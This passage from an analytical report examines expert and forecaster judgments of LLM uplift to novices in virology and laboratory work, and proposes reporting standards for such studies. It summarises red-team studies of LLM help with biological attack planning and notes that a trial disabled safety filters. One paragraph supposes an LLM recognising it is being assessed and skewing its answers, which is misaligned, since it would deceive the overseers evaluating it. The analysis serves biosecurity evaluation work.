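- second forecaster: 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.25 × 24.8 = 11.9

The second forecaster does better, despite having the same median, for recognising that a result as low as 5% was quite possible.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The two surveys had different participants, so the same people did not necessarily make both errors. The news about o3 came out between the surveys, and it may have contributed to the later overestimate if some forecasters assumed that a model that outperformed virologists on a written test would also be a good laboratory tutor.

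#### Written and practical skill

The most obvious explanation is that answering questions and doing experiments are different skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its novices used LLMs of about the same generation but did all their work on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between having LLMs and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without LLMs.

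LLMs raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1% to 27.7%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. In the laboratory trial, the highest odds ratio for any task was about 1.8, for growing cells.

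*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is probably right, but the studies differ in more than the type of work. The computer study scored people on individual tasks, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial required success on three difficult tasks in a row. So few people succeeded at all three that the trial could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

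The computer study's comparison of novices with experts also favors the novices. Novices using LLMs scored higher than the experts on the virology test, where the experts averaged 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks in the study.

LLMs did not help on every computer task. On a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with LLMs and 58.2% without. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the main scientific paper on the subject removed much of the advantage LLMs might have had in finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so this result is less reliable than the others.

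#### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier to doing biology would expect the pattern in these two studies. LLMs can explain a technique, but a novice still has to learn what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. During the trial, the LLM users also became less convinced that LLMs were helping them.

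However, the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded, and LLMs gave the clearest benefit on this task. Assembling DNA was much harder for both groups. Participants had to analyse sequences on a computer and choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work, and the LLMs often got the sequences and materials wrong. A large part of the difficulty therefore came from the models' wrong answers rather than from novices' lack of manual skill.

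The success rates the researchers assumed when planning the study follow the same pattern. For growing cells with only the internet, they assumed 53%, close to the actual 55%, although Hong and colleagues write that success was much higher than anticipated. For assembling DNA, they assumed 58.5% without LLMs and 85.5% with them, but the actual rates were 18% without and 16% with.

The trial therefore gives some support to Donoughe's argument that scientists exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, although people often cite it as evidence against that argument. The support is limited because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and nobody tested whether they could have managed without these. Forecasts also depend on whether mistakes in sequence analysis or a lack of practical skill held novices back more. Hong and colleagues note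 that newer AI tools made for biology make far fewer mistakes in sequence analysis. Success rates could rise quickly if those mistakes were the main obstacle, but would probably rise more slowly if it was practical skill.

#### Misjudging novices

Forecasters, especially the virologists, also overestimated what novices could do without AI. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they began. Experts had disagreed strongly about novices' basic ability before the trial, according to one of the trial's senior authors in a post published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

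To estimate how much of the error this could explain, suppose each group of forecasters had known that 6.6% of novices would succeed with only the internet, and had multiplied that rate by the ratio implied by their own predictions.

| Forecasters | Original prediction with LLMs | Prediction with the correct baseline | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 27% | 14.8% | 9.6 points |
| Superforecasters | 16.2% | 13.0% | 7.8 points |
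| Virologists | 40% | 8.8% | 3.6 points |

About nine tenths of the virologists' error disappears, but less than a third of the superforecasters' does. The virologists seem to have been wrong mostly about novices' baseline performance, and the superforecasters mostly about how much LLMs would help novices. This calculation uses ratios of medians, so it has the weakness described earlier, and it assumes that forecasters think of uplift as a multiple of the baseline.

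Overestimating people's abilities could even explain both surprises. If participants in the earlier survey thought a team of top virologists would get most of the test questions right, they would have expected AI to take a long time to catch up. Individual virologists averaged only about 22%. This explanation works only if the participants did not already know the virologists' scores.

Forecasters' general optimism about experiments may have added to the error. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments tested by social scientists. The trial designers' own planning figure for the LLM group, 40.4%, was slightly further from the result than the virologists' median.

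#### What the trial may have missed

Some forecasters may have been right about what LLMs can do for a determined user but wrong about how the people in the trial would use them. Participants received hourly pay, had a few hours of training in using LLMs and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. Someone with a strong personal reason to succeed would presumably have worked harder. Usage among the LLM users also ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs process.

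According to METR's post, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, even though the models can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. The true share may be lower because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

The computer study suggests that novices don't get the best performance out of LLMs. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using LLMs scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which novices with LLMs outscored every model, but a few participants had found its questions online.

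Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much participants used LLMs and whether they succeeded at growing cells. They take this as evidence against the idea that more use improves results. But the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from a 29% decrease to a 173% increase in the odds of success for each standard deviation of extra use. Participants who were struggling may also have asked the LLMs more questions, which would hide any benefit.

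The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience, so it provides little evidence about skilled users, who might gain more than novices. Even within the trial, success was concentrated among a few capable people. At least five of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus also assembled the DNA, compared with at most nine of the other 67 in that group. Participants who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test were also more likely to grow cells successfully. A study of people with some laboratory experience could therefore give a very different estimate of uplift.

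The trial may also overstate what novices could do in practice. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the tasks and switched off the LLMs' safety filters. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. METR acknowledges in its post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends that future studies investigate this.

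The best supported of these explanations is that experts misjudged novices, since the trial directly measured how novices performed without AI. There is probably also a gap between written and practical skill, but its size is unclear, and the results for growing cells and assembling DNA suggest that "practical" is too broad a category. It is plausible that better users would have gained much more, but this is mostly untested.

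### How forecasters changed their minds

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of the 65 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

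Forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk slightly, which makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an outbreak. They lowered their estimates of how many novices could complete the whole process of making a virus by considerably more. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that 50% of novices with LLMs succeeded at the core tasks in a future trial. The median risk estimate was then 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded, so ten times as many successful novices raised the estimated risk about fourfold.

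The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

These forecasts are surprisingly low and close together, given how wrong the earlier ones were. In a repeat with 77 people using LLMs, exactly five would have to succeed for the result to fall between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were 7%, this would happen only about 18% of the time. The narrow range reflects agreement among the forecasters, not how certain each of them was, and they may have agreed mainly because they had all just seen the 5.2% figure.

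The forecasters may now be wrongly assuming that AI will improve slowly, as participants did with the virology test. If 12 of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded in a 2026 trial, the success rate would be about 16%, more than twice the new forecast and almost exactly what the superforecasters had expected for 2025.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the mid-2025 trial with newer models, and the September review still relied on that trial for its evidence on hands-on work. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests are still a good guide. Developers released four new frontier models while the first trial was under way, so even that schedule would leave many models untested.

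According to the same post, a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's figure of $2.9 million for the written test LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year.

A repeat of the same size might miss a real effect, even if LLMs doubled the success rate. If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, using the same kind of one-sided test as Hong and colleagues. With 77 in each group, they could still detect a very large effect, such as a success rate of 25% or more with LLMs. For smaller effects, they would learn more from tasks like growing cells, which enough people complete for a difference between the groups to show.

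## Limits that all these methods share

Larger trials would give experts better evidence, but organisers of interviews, committees and surveys still have to decide whom to invite and how much to publish, and the AI systems keep changing during the work. Readers also tend to treat a finding about capability as a finding about risk.

### Who is asked

The participant list in NTI's 2023 report suggests how invitations can follow professional networks. According to the authors' biographies, Sarah Carter had worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the list includes one person from each. Two of the draft's three named reviewers had also been participants, so they were partly reviewing an account of their own opinions.

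Other studies drew on some of the same organisations. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four early red-team studies of whether LLMs could help someone plan a biological attack, and found that Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had been involved in three of them.

| Organisation | Role in NTI's 2023 study | Roles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | Two participants, one of them also a reviewer | Involved in red-team studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic |
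| RAND | Two participants | Ran one of those studies, held the Paris workshop with NTI and co-published the Global Risk Index |
| Google DeepMind | Two participants, and staff reviewed the draft | An employee sat on the National Academies committee |
| Engineering Biology Research Consortium | One participant | Wrote the roadmap; the Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts there |

The table shows shared organisations, which is weaker evidence of overlap than shared people. Several studies withhold names, so outsiders can't count how many people took part in more than one. Sceptics also rely on the same small field. Peppin and colleagues, who think popular fears about AI and biology go beyond the evidence, argue that few people have the skills and materials for an attack. They cite an estimate of 30,000 people worldwide, partly from Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who is on NTI's list.

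Some participants have a stake in the answer. Four of NTI's 27 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would have to follow any new rules on AI models. Staff at biosecurity organisations have the opposite interest, since their funding depends on donors and governments taking the risk seriously. One of NTI's authors, Jaime Yassif, previously managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Yassif's biography says these grants "rebuilt the field". People in that field may come to share the foundation's view of which risks matter, even if nobody deliberately changes an answer to please it.

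The sceptics have interests too. Four of the 13 people who wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop LLMs. The paper recommends concentrating on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, which would spare both companies some scrutiny. The recommendation may still be right. Most of the other contributors worked at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that does not sell models.

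It would be better to record each expert's employer and main source of funding, and report each group's answers separately, than to exclude everyone with a stake. Exclusion would remove nearly everyone who has used the companies' unreleased models. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, for example, the gap between policy experts and industry was more informative than the overall percentage.

Energy researchers have measured how the choice of experts and the survey design affected the answers in past elicitations. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* pools 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. A similar analysis for AI and biology would need comparable questions and a record of who gave which answer, and few of the studies so far provide both.

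#### Experts who know only half the subject

Few people know both AI and laboratory biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants thought that meaningful estimates require people with deep knowledge of both AI and the field it affects, and that such people are very rare. The workshop had this problem too, since its 22 experts came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. That list does not include biology, although the paper covers biological threats.

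Organisers can help experts with the parts of the task they don't know. Murray and colleagues gave specialists practice in estimating probabilities, and superforecasters questioned the specialists' reasons during the discussion. In most of his studies, Morgan has brought a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation to defend yet. The junior researcher points out when an expert's answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often the expert knows it and explains why it deserves little weight, which is useful to record.

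Another option is to split the question. AI researchers could estimate how often next year's models will give correct advice on a laboratory problem, and biologists could estimate how much correct advice would help a novice. This would work only if both groups meant the same thing by "correct".

Experts should also be able to decline a question. If a protein designer guesses, with very low confidence, that the chance of a terrorist attack is 5%, the guess still affects the average. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the questionnaire let experts say that they had very low confidence but not that a question was outside their expertise. The experts objected because they considered the difference very important.

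Some researchers have tried replacing scarce experts with LLMs that simulate them. This is cheap, and Jackson and colleagues cite promising work in which the simulated experts' estimates closely tracked those of humans. But they also warn of circularity, since an LLM would be helping to estimate the danger of LLMs. A more capable model might recognise that it is being assessed and give biased answers. Jackson and colleagues don't rule the method out, but they want researchers to validate it first and humans to oversee it. Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than real ones, even where the simulated ones forecast better.

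### Why agreement among connected experts counts for less

Averaging the estimates of 21 experts partly cancels their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated. But experts who read the same papers and attend the same meetings may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging cannot correct that.

The effect can be calculated under simple assumptions. Suppose that n experts each make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from this many independent experts:

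n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 21 experts, the number NTI consulted for its first horizon scan, and an assumed r of 0.3, this gives 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.3) = 21 / 7 = 3. The 21 experts carry the weight of about three independent ones. The result depends heavily on r:

| Assumed r | Independent experts that 21 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Inviting more people from the same network hardly helps. At r = 0.3, adding another 100 experts raises the equivalent number of independent experts only from 3 to about 3.3, and the limit for a panel of any size, 1/r, is also about 3.3. Experts simulated by LLMs would probably be worse, because LLMs learn from much the same text. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is also an assumption, 100 of them would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts.

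A more varied panel would help much more. Suppose the organisers instead chose seven experts from each of three separate networks, with r = 0.3 inside each network and no correlation between networks. Each group would be worth 2.5 independent experts, and the three groups together would be worth 7.5. The organisers would get two and a half times as much information from the same number of people. In practice, it would be difficult to find three unconnected networks, so the real gain would be smaller.

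No study of AI and biology appears to have measured r, the correlation between experts' errors. Organisers cannot estimate it from how much experts agree, since experts who are all correct also agree. They need questions with known answers to check whether experts err in the same direction. Parry and colleagues had 77 forecasters and 12 such questions, which would be enough for a rough estimate, but only for questions about one laboratory trial.

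Shared errors can last a long time even in a mature science. Morgan shows that for more than two decades in the twentieth century, the published uncertainty range for the recommended speed of light did not include the value physicists now consider best. Physicists had excellent instruments and could repeat their measurements, whereas experts on AI and bioterrorism can do very little to check a shared assumption.

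A defender of these panels could reply that connected experts often agree because they share good evidence, and the formula applies only to their errors. It also applies only to averages. An interviewer who wants to know what might go wrong with an automated laboratory needs only one expert to mention a problem the others missed, even if the other 20 all know each other. The formula is therefore a stronger objection to a survey median, or to a statement that "experts agree", than to a list of concerns with the reasons for each. Discussion can add correlation, but it doesn't have to make people overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays, found that experts became more uncertain as they became more consistent.

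### Answers about earlier models

NTI closed the interviews for its spring 2026 scan around 1 April, then had to add a section on two models released that month, Claude Mythos Preview (8 April) and GPT-5.5 (23 April). The original text reports "incremental advances across multiple fronts", but the added section is titled "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities".

The added section kept the scan from being out of date on the day it appeared. NTI reports the views of the experts it interviewed for the earlier period, but for the two new models it relies largely on the companies' benchmark results and system cards and mentions no new interviews. Readers therefore don't learn whether Mythos would have changed the experts' forecasts. NTI also says that OpenAI's GPT-5 family has had a new release roughly every six weeks. If that continues, each half-yearly scan will have to cover about four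 releases from OpenAI alone.

Other studies have taken several months to publish their results:

| Study | Experts or participants finished | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies report | October 2024 (last public meeting) | March 2025 | 5 months |
| RAND and NTI workshop | February 2025 | September 2025 | 7 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
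| Federation of American Scientists workshop | June 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Laboratory trial with novices | August 2025 | 2026 | At least 4 months |

The laboratory trial doesn't look unusually slow in this table, but the table leaves out preparation time. The researchers had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit 153 people before anyone entered the laboratory. METR estimates that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A new trial would take too long to inform the release decision, as would most workshops and surveys.

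METR's post suggests several ways to reduce the lag. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants an additional model is cheap once the laboratory and staff are in place. If decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. Survey organisers could keep a standing panel and send it two or three questions within a week of each major release. The panel would have little time to use the new model, but its answers would at least show whether anyone had changed their mind.

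Late evidence is still useful if a decision can be reversed. When a trial shows that a model is riskier than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the safeguards if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if people have already downloaded the model's files. METR accepts that its proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on this difference, and on the risk between trials being tolerable.

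Some findings last longer than others. About 7% of novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks with only the internet, and a new LLM doesn't change that result. Later trials can compare their results with this figure, although the baseline may change as ordinary web search includes more AI-written answers. Experts' explanations of why a technique is difficult should also outlast their opinion of a particular chatbot. A study can help readers judge which findings will last by stating which models its experts had used and which findings depend on those models.

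### What organisers keep secret

Organisers and AI companies withhold details mainly because the details are information hazards or commercially confidential. The Global Risk Index, for example, doesn't name its tools because of the information hazard. Outsiders may then be unable to repeat a study by putting the same questions to different experts to see whether the answers hold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies often use private internal tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which makes the decision hard for others to verify. Some earlier studies also left out basic information. According to Peppin and colleagues, RAND's red-team study did not specify which LLMs it tested, and Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 gave neither the number of red-teamers nor their expertise.

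Restricted access adds to the problem. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to vetted cybersecurity partners, so most of the biologists NTI might have asked could not try it. NTI notes the same trade-off with private biological AI tools, where limited access may prevent some misuse but leaves outsiders knowing less about what the tools can do.

Complete secrecy is rarely necessary. Carter and colleagues published their main questions about capability, and another team could put them to new experts without creating any hazard. But the original interview notes are private, so if the results differed, the new team could not tell whether the difference came from the experts or from how each team summarised their answers.

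The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants at its workshop proposed making the findings from this kind of evidence public and giving the sensitive details to selected people through a protected channel. Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure. The participants Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe asked for ways that AI and biosecurity specialists could share information while preserving privacy.

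The public version of an expert survey could include the wording of every harmless question, the number of people invited, the number who declined, and every answer without the expert's name. If a question is itself hazardous, the organisers could publish a harmless one of the same form. Vetted reviewers would see the rest and could then publicly confirm that the summary matches the answers. On a small panel, readers might identify an expert from their employer, field and country, so the organisers would have to use broad categories such as "industry" and "Europe".

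If organisers share the protected material only with reviewers they already trust, those reviewers will probably come from the same networks as the experts, which weakens the review. One solution is to include a statistician from outside biosecurity, who can check how the organisers recruited the experts and combined their answers without seeing any hazardous biology.

Readers should give less weight to claims they cannot check, even when organisers have good reasons for withholding the evidence. Some material is kept secret even from most specialists for security, and experts may be franker when they are anonymous. Organisers can help by saying which reason applies to each omission. "We have left out 12 questions because they could help an attacker" is more informative than "details are confidential", and it lets a vetted reviewer check the claim.

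### From capability to risk

An early red-team study shows how quickly people can infer a risk from a capability. Three groups of students with no scientific training used LLMs to look for information about how to cause a pandemic. According to Peppin and colleagues, the researchers concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The study did not compare the LLMs with an internet search, and the students did no laboratory work.

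Peppin and colleagues argued that many of the studies available in 2024 were speculative or gave too little detail about their methods, and that most examined only whether somebody could find information or write a plan, not the later stages of an attack. They knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at those later stages. They recommended analysing the whole chain of stages instead of testing only a model's biological knowledge.

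The critics also claimed more than their evidence supported. Three of the four red-team studies compared LLMs with the internet, and the critics wrote in their summary that all three found a "non-significant increase in risk", but their table lists the statistical significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The studies also scored plans and information, so they could not measure an increase in risk. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the LLMs and biological tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk, when a more careful conclusion would have been that nobody had shown that they did.

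The trials published in 2026 address part of this criticism. The laboratory trial tested the missing connection between good written answers and physical work, one of several, and found no significant benefit from LLMs across the core tasks. Novices did benefit from LLMs in the study of computer tasks, so the 2024 finding that LLMs added little to a web search no longer holds for newer models.

Neither trial measured risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate risk with a simpler formula than Righetti's, multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. A laboratory trial provides evidence about only part of the probability of success, and even a large improvement among novices might have little effect on total risk. In a hypothetical case where trained biologists account for a yearly risk of 0.10% and novices for 0.01%, if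 AI doubles the novices' success rate and nothing else changes, the total rises from 0.11% to 0.12%. If AI also led ten times as many novices to try, the total would rise to 0.30%, but no trial can show whether it would have that effect.

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks, using illustrative values of their own. For biology, they judged the public evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold, so they list the missing evidence instead. Righetti filled similar gaps with expert estimates and wide ranges. A government that has to act this year may need numbers like Righetti's, but it should keep track of which are measurements and which are estimates. Writing about elicitation in general, Jackson and colleagues say that modellers rely on experts partly because existing tests don't measure what a risk model needs, and that too much elicitation can hide the need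 for better tests.

#### Deciding what is tolerable first

The laboratory trial shows why the experts who spoke to NTI wanted risk tolerances set before anyone interprets test results. Suppose a government had announced in early 2025 that it would require stronger safeguards if LLMs raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect. The trial's estimate was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the result would have been clearly below the threshold. If the threshold had been 5 points, the same trial would have been inconclusive, and officials would have known that they needed a larger one. Without a threshold, officials can disagree about whether the result is reassuring, because the interval includes an increase of up to 6.9 points.

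Existing laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specify how severe an event must be, but not how probable it must be before a company has to act. Both laws deal with catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

Biologists should not set the risk tolerance alone. A virologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but has no special authority to decide how much extra risk the public should accept in return for better medicines. Officials may choose a fixed threshold on poor evidence, and a company may be satisfied with a model that falls just below it. But a government can openly revise a published threshold when better evidence arrives. Without one, the people interpreting a result can choose a standard that suits them after seeing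 it.

Some decisions don't require an exact estimate of risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different totals but the same answer about which safeguard would help most. If experts disagree a hundredfold about the chance of an epidemic but nearly all rank screening DNA orders above some other measure, a government can act on the ranking. It would need much stronger evidence, including a credible upper limit on the risk, to declare an AI model safe enough to release.

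### A reporting checklist

General guidance on elicitation covers many of these problems. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA's) *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, steps to reduce psychological bias and a record of the experts' reasons. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, adds that organisers should repeatedly test and refine their procedure. All this takes time and money. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the main weakness of EFSA's formal procedure is the resources needed to do it well.

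Reporting takes much less work, since organisers already have most of the information. The following checklist applies these points to studies of AI and biology. Most recommendations on elicitation have little experimental evidence behind them, so the checklist is mainly meant to let readers judge a study for themselves.

1. **Question.** Give the exact wording and any deadline, and say whether the question is about capability, uplift or risk.
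2. **AI systems.** Name the models or tools that the experts had in mind, and say which ones they had used themselves.
3. **Recruitment.** Explain where the organisers looked for experts, and how many people they invited, how many declined and how many dropped out.
4. **Expertise.** Count the experts who know AI, laboratory biology or both, and report how many said that a question was outside their expertise.
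5. **Interests.** Name the study's funder, describe the experts' employers by type, and say how many experts had taken part in earlier studies on the subject.
6. **Briefing.** Publish any background papers or opening talks, with their authors, and describe any training or practice questions.
7. **Interaction.** Say whether the experts saw each other's answers, and keep the answers they gave beforehand.
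8. **Results.** Show how many people took each side and how many had no opinion. For probabilities, show every answer before combining them, and state the rule for combining them.
9. **Reasons.** Record the main arguments, including those that only one expert made.
10. **Dates.** Give the dates of the first and last answers, and say what kind of new model or result would be a reason to ask again.
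11. **Omissions.** Say what the organisers withheld, whether the reason was safety or confidentiality, and who outside the team has seen it.
12. **Interpretation.** State any risk tolerance that somebody set before the results came in, and list the steps between capability and harm that the study did not examine.
13. **Follow-up.** Say who will compare the predictions with what happens, and when.
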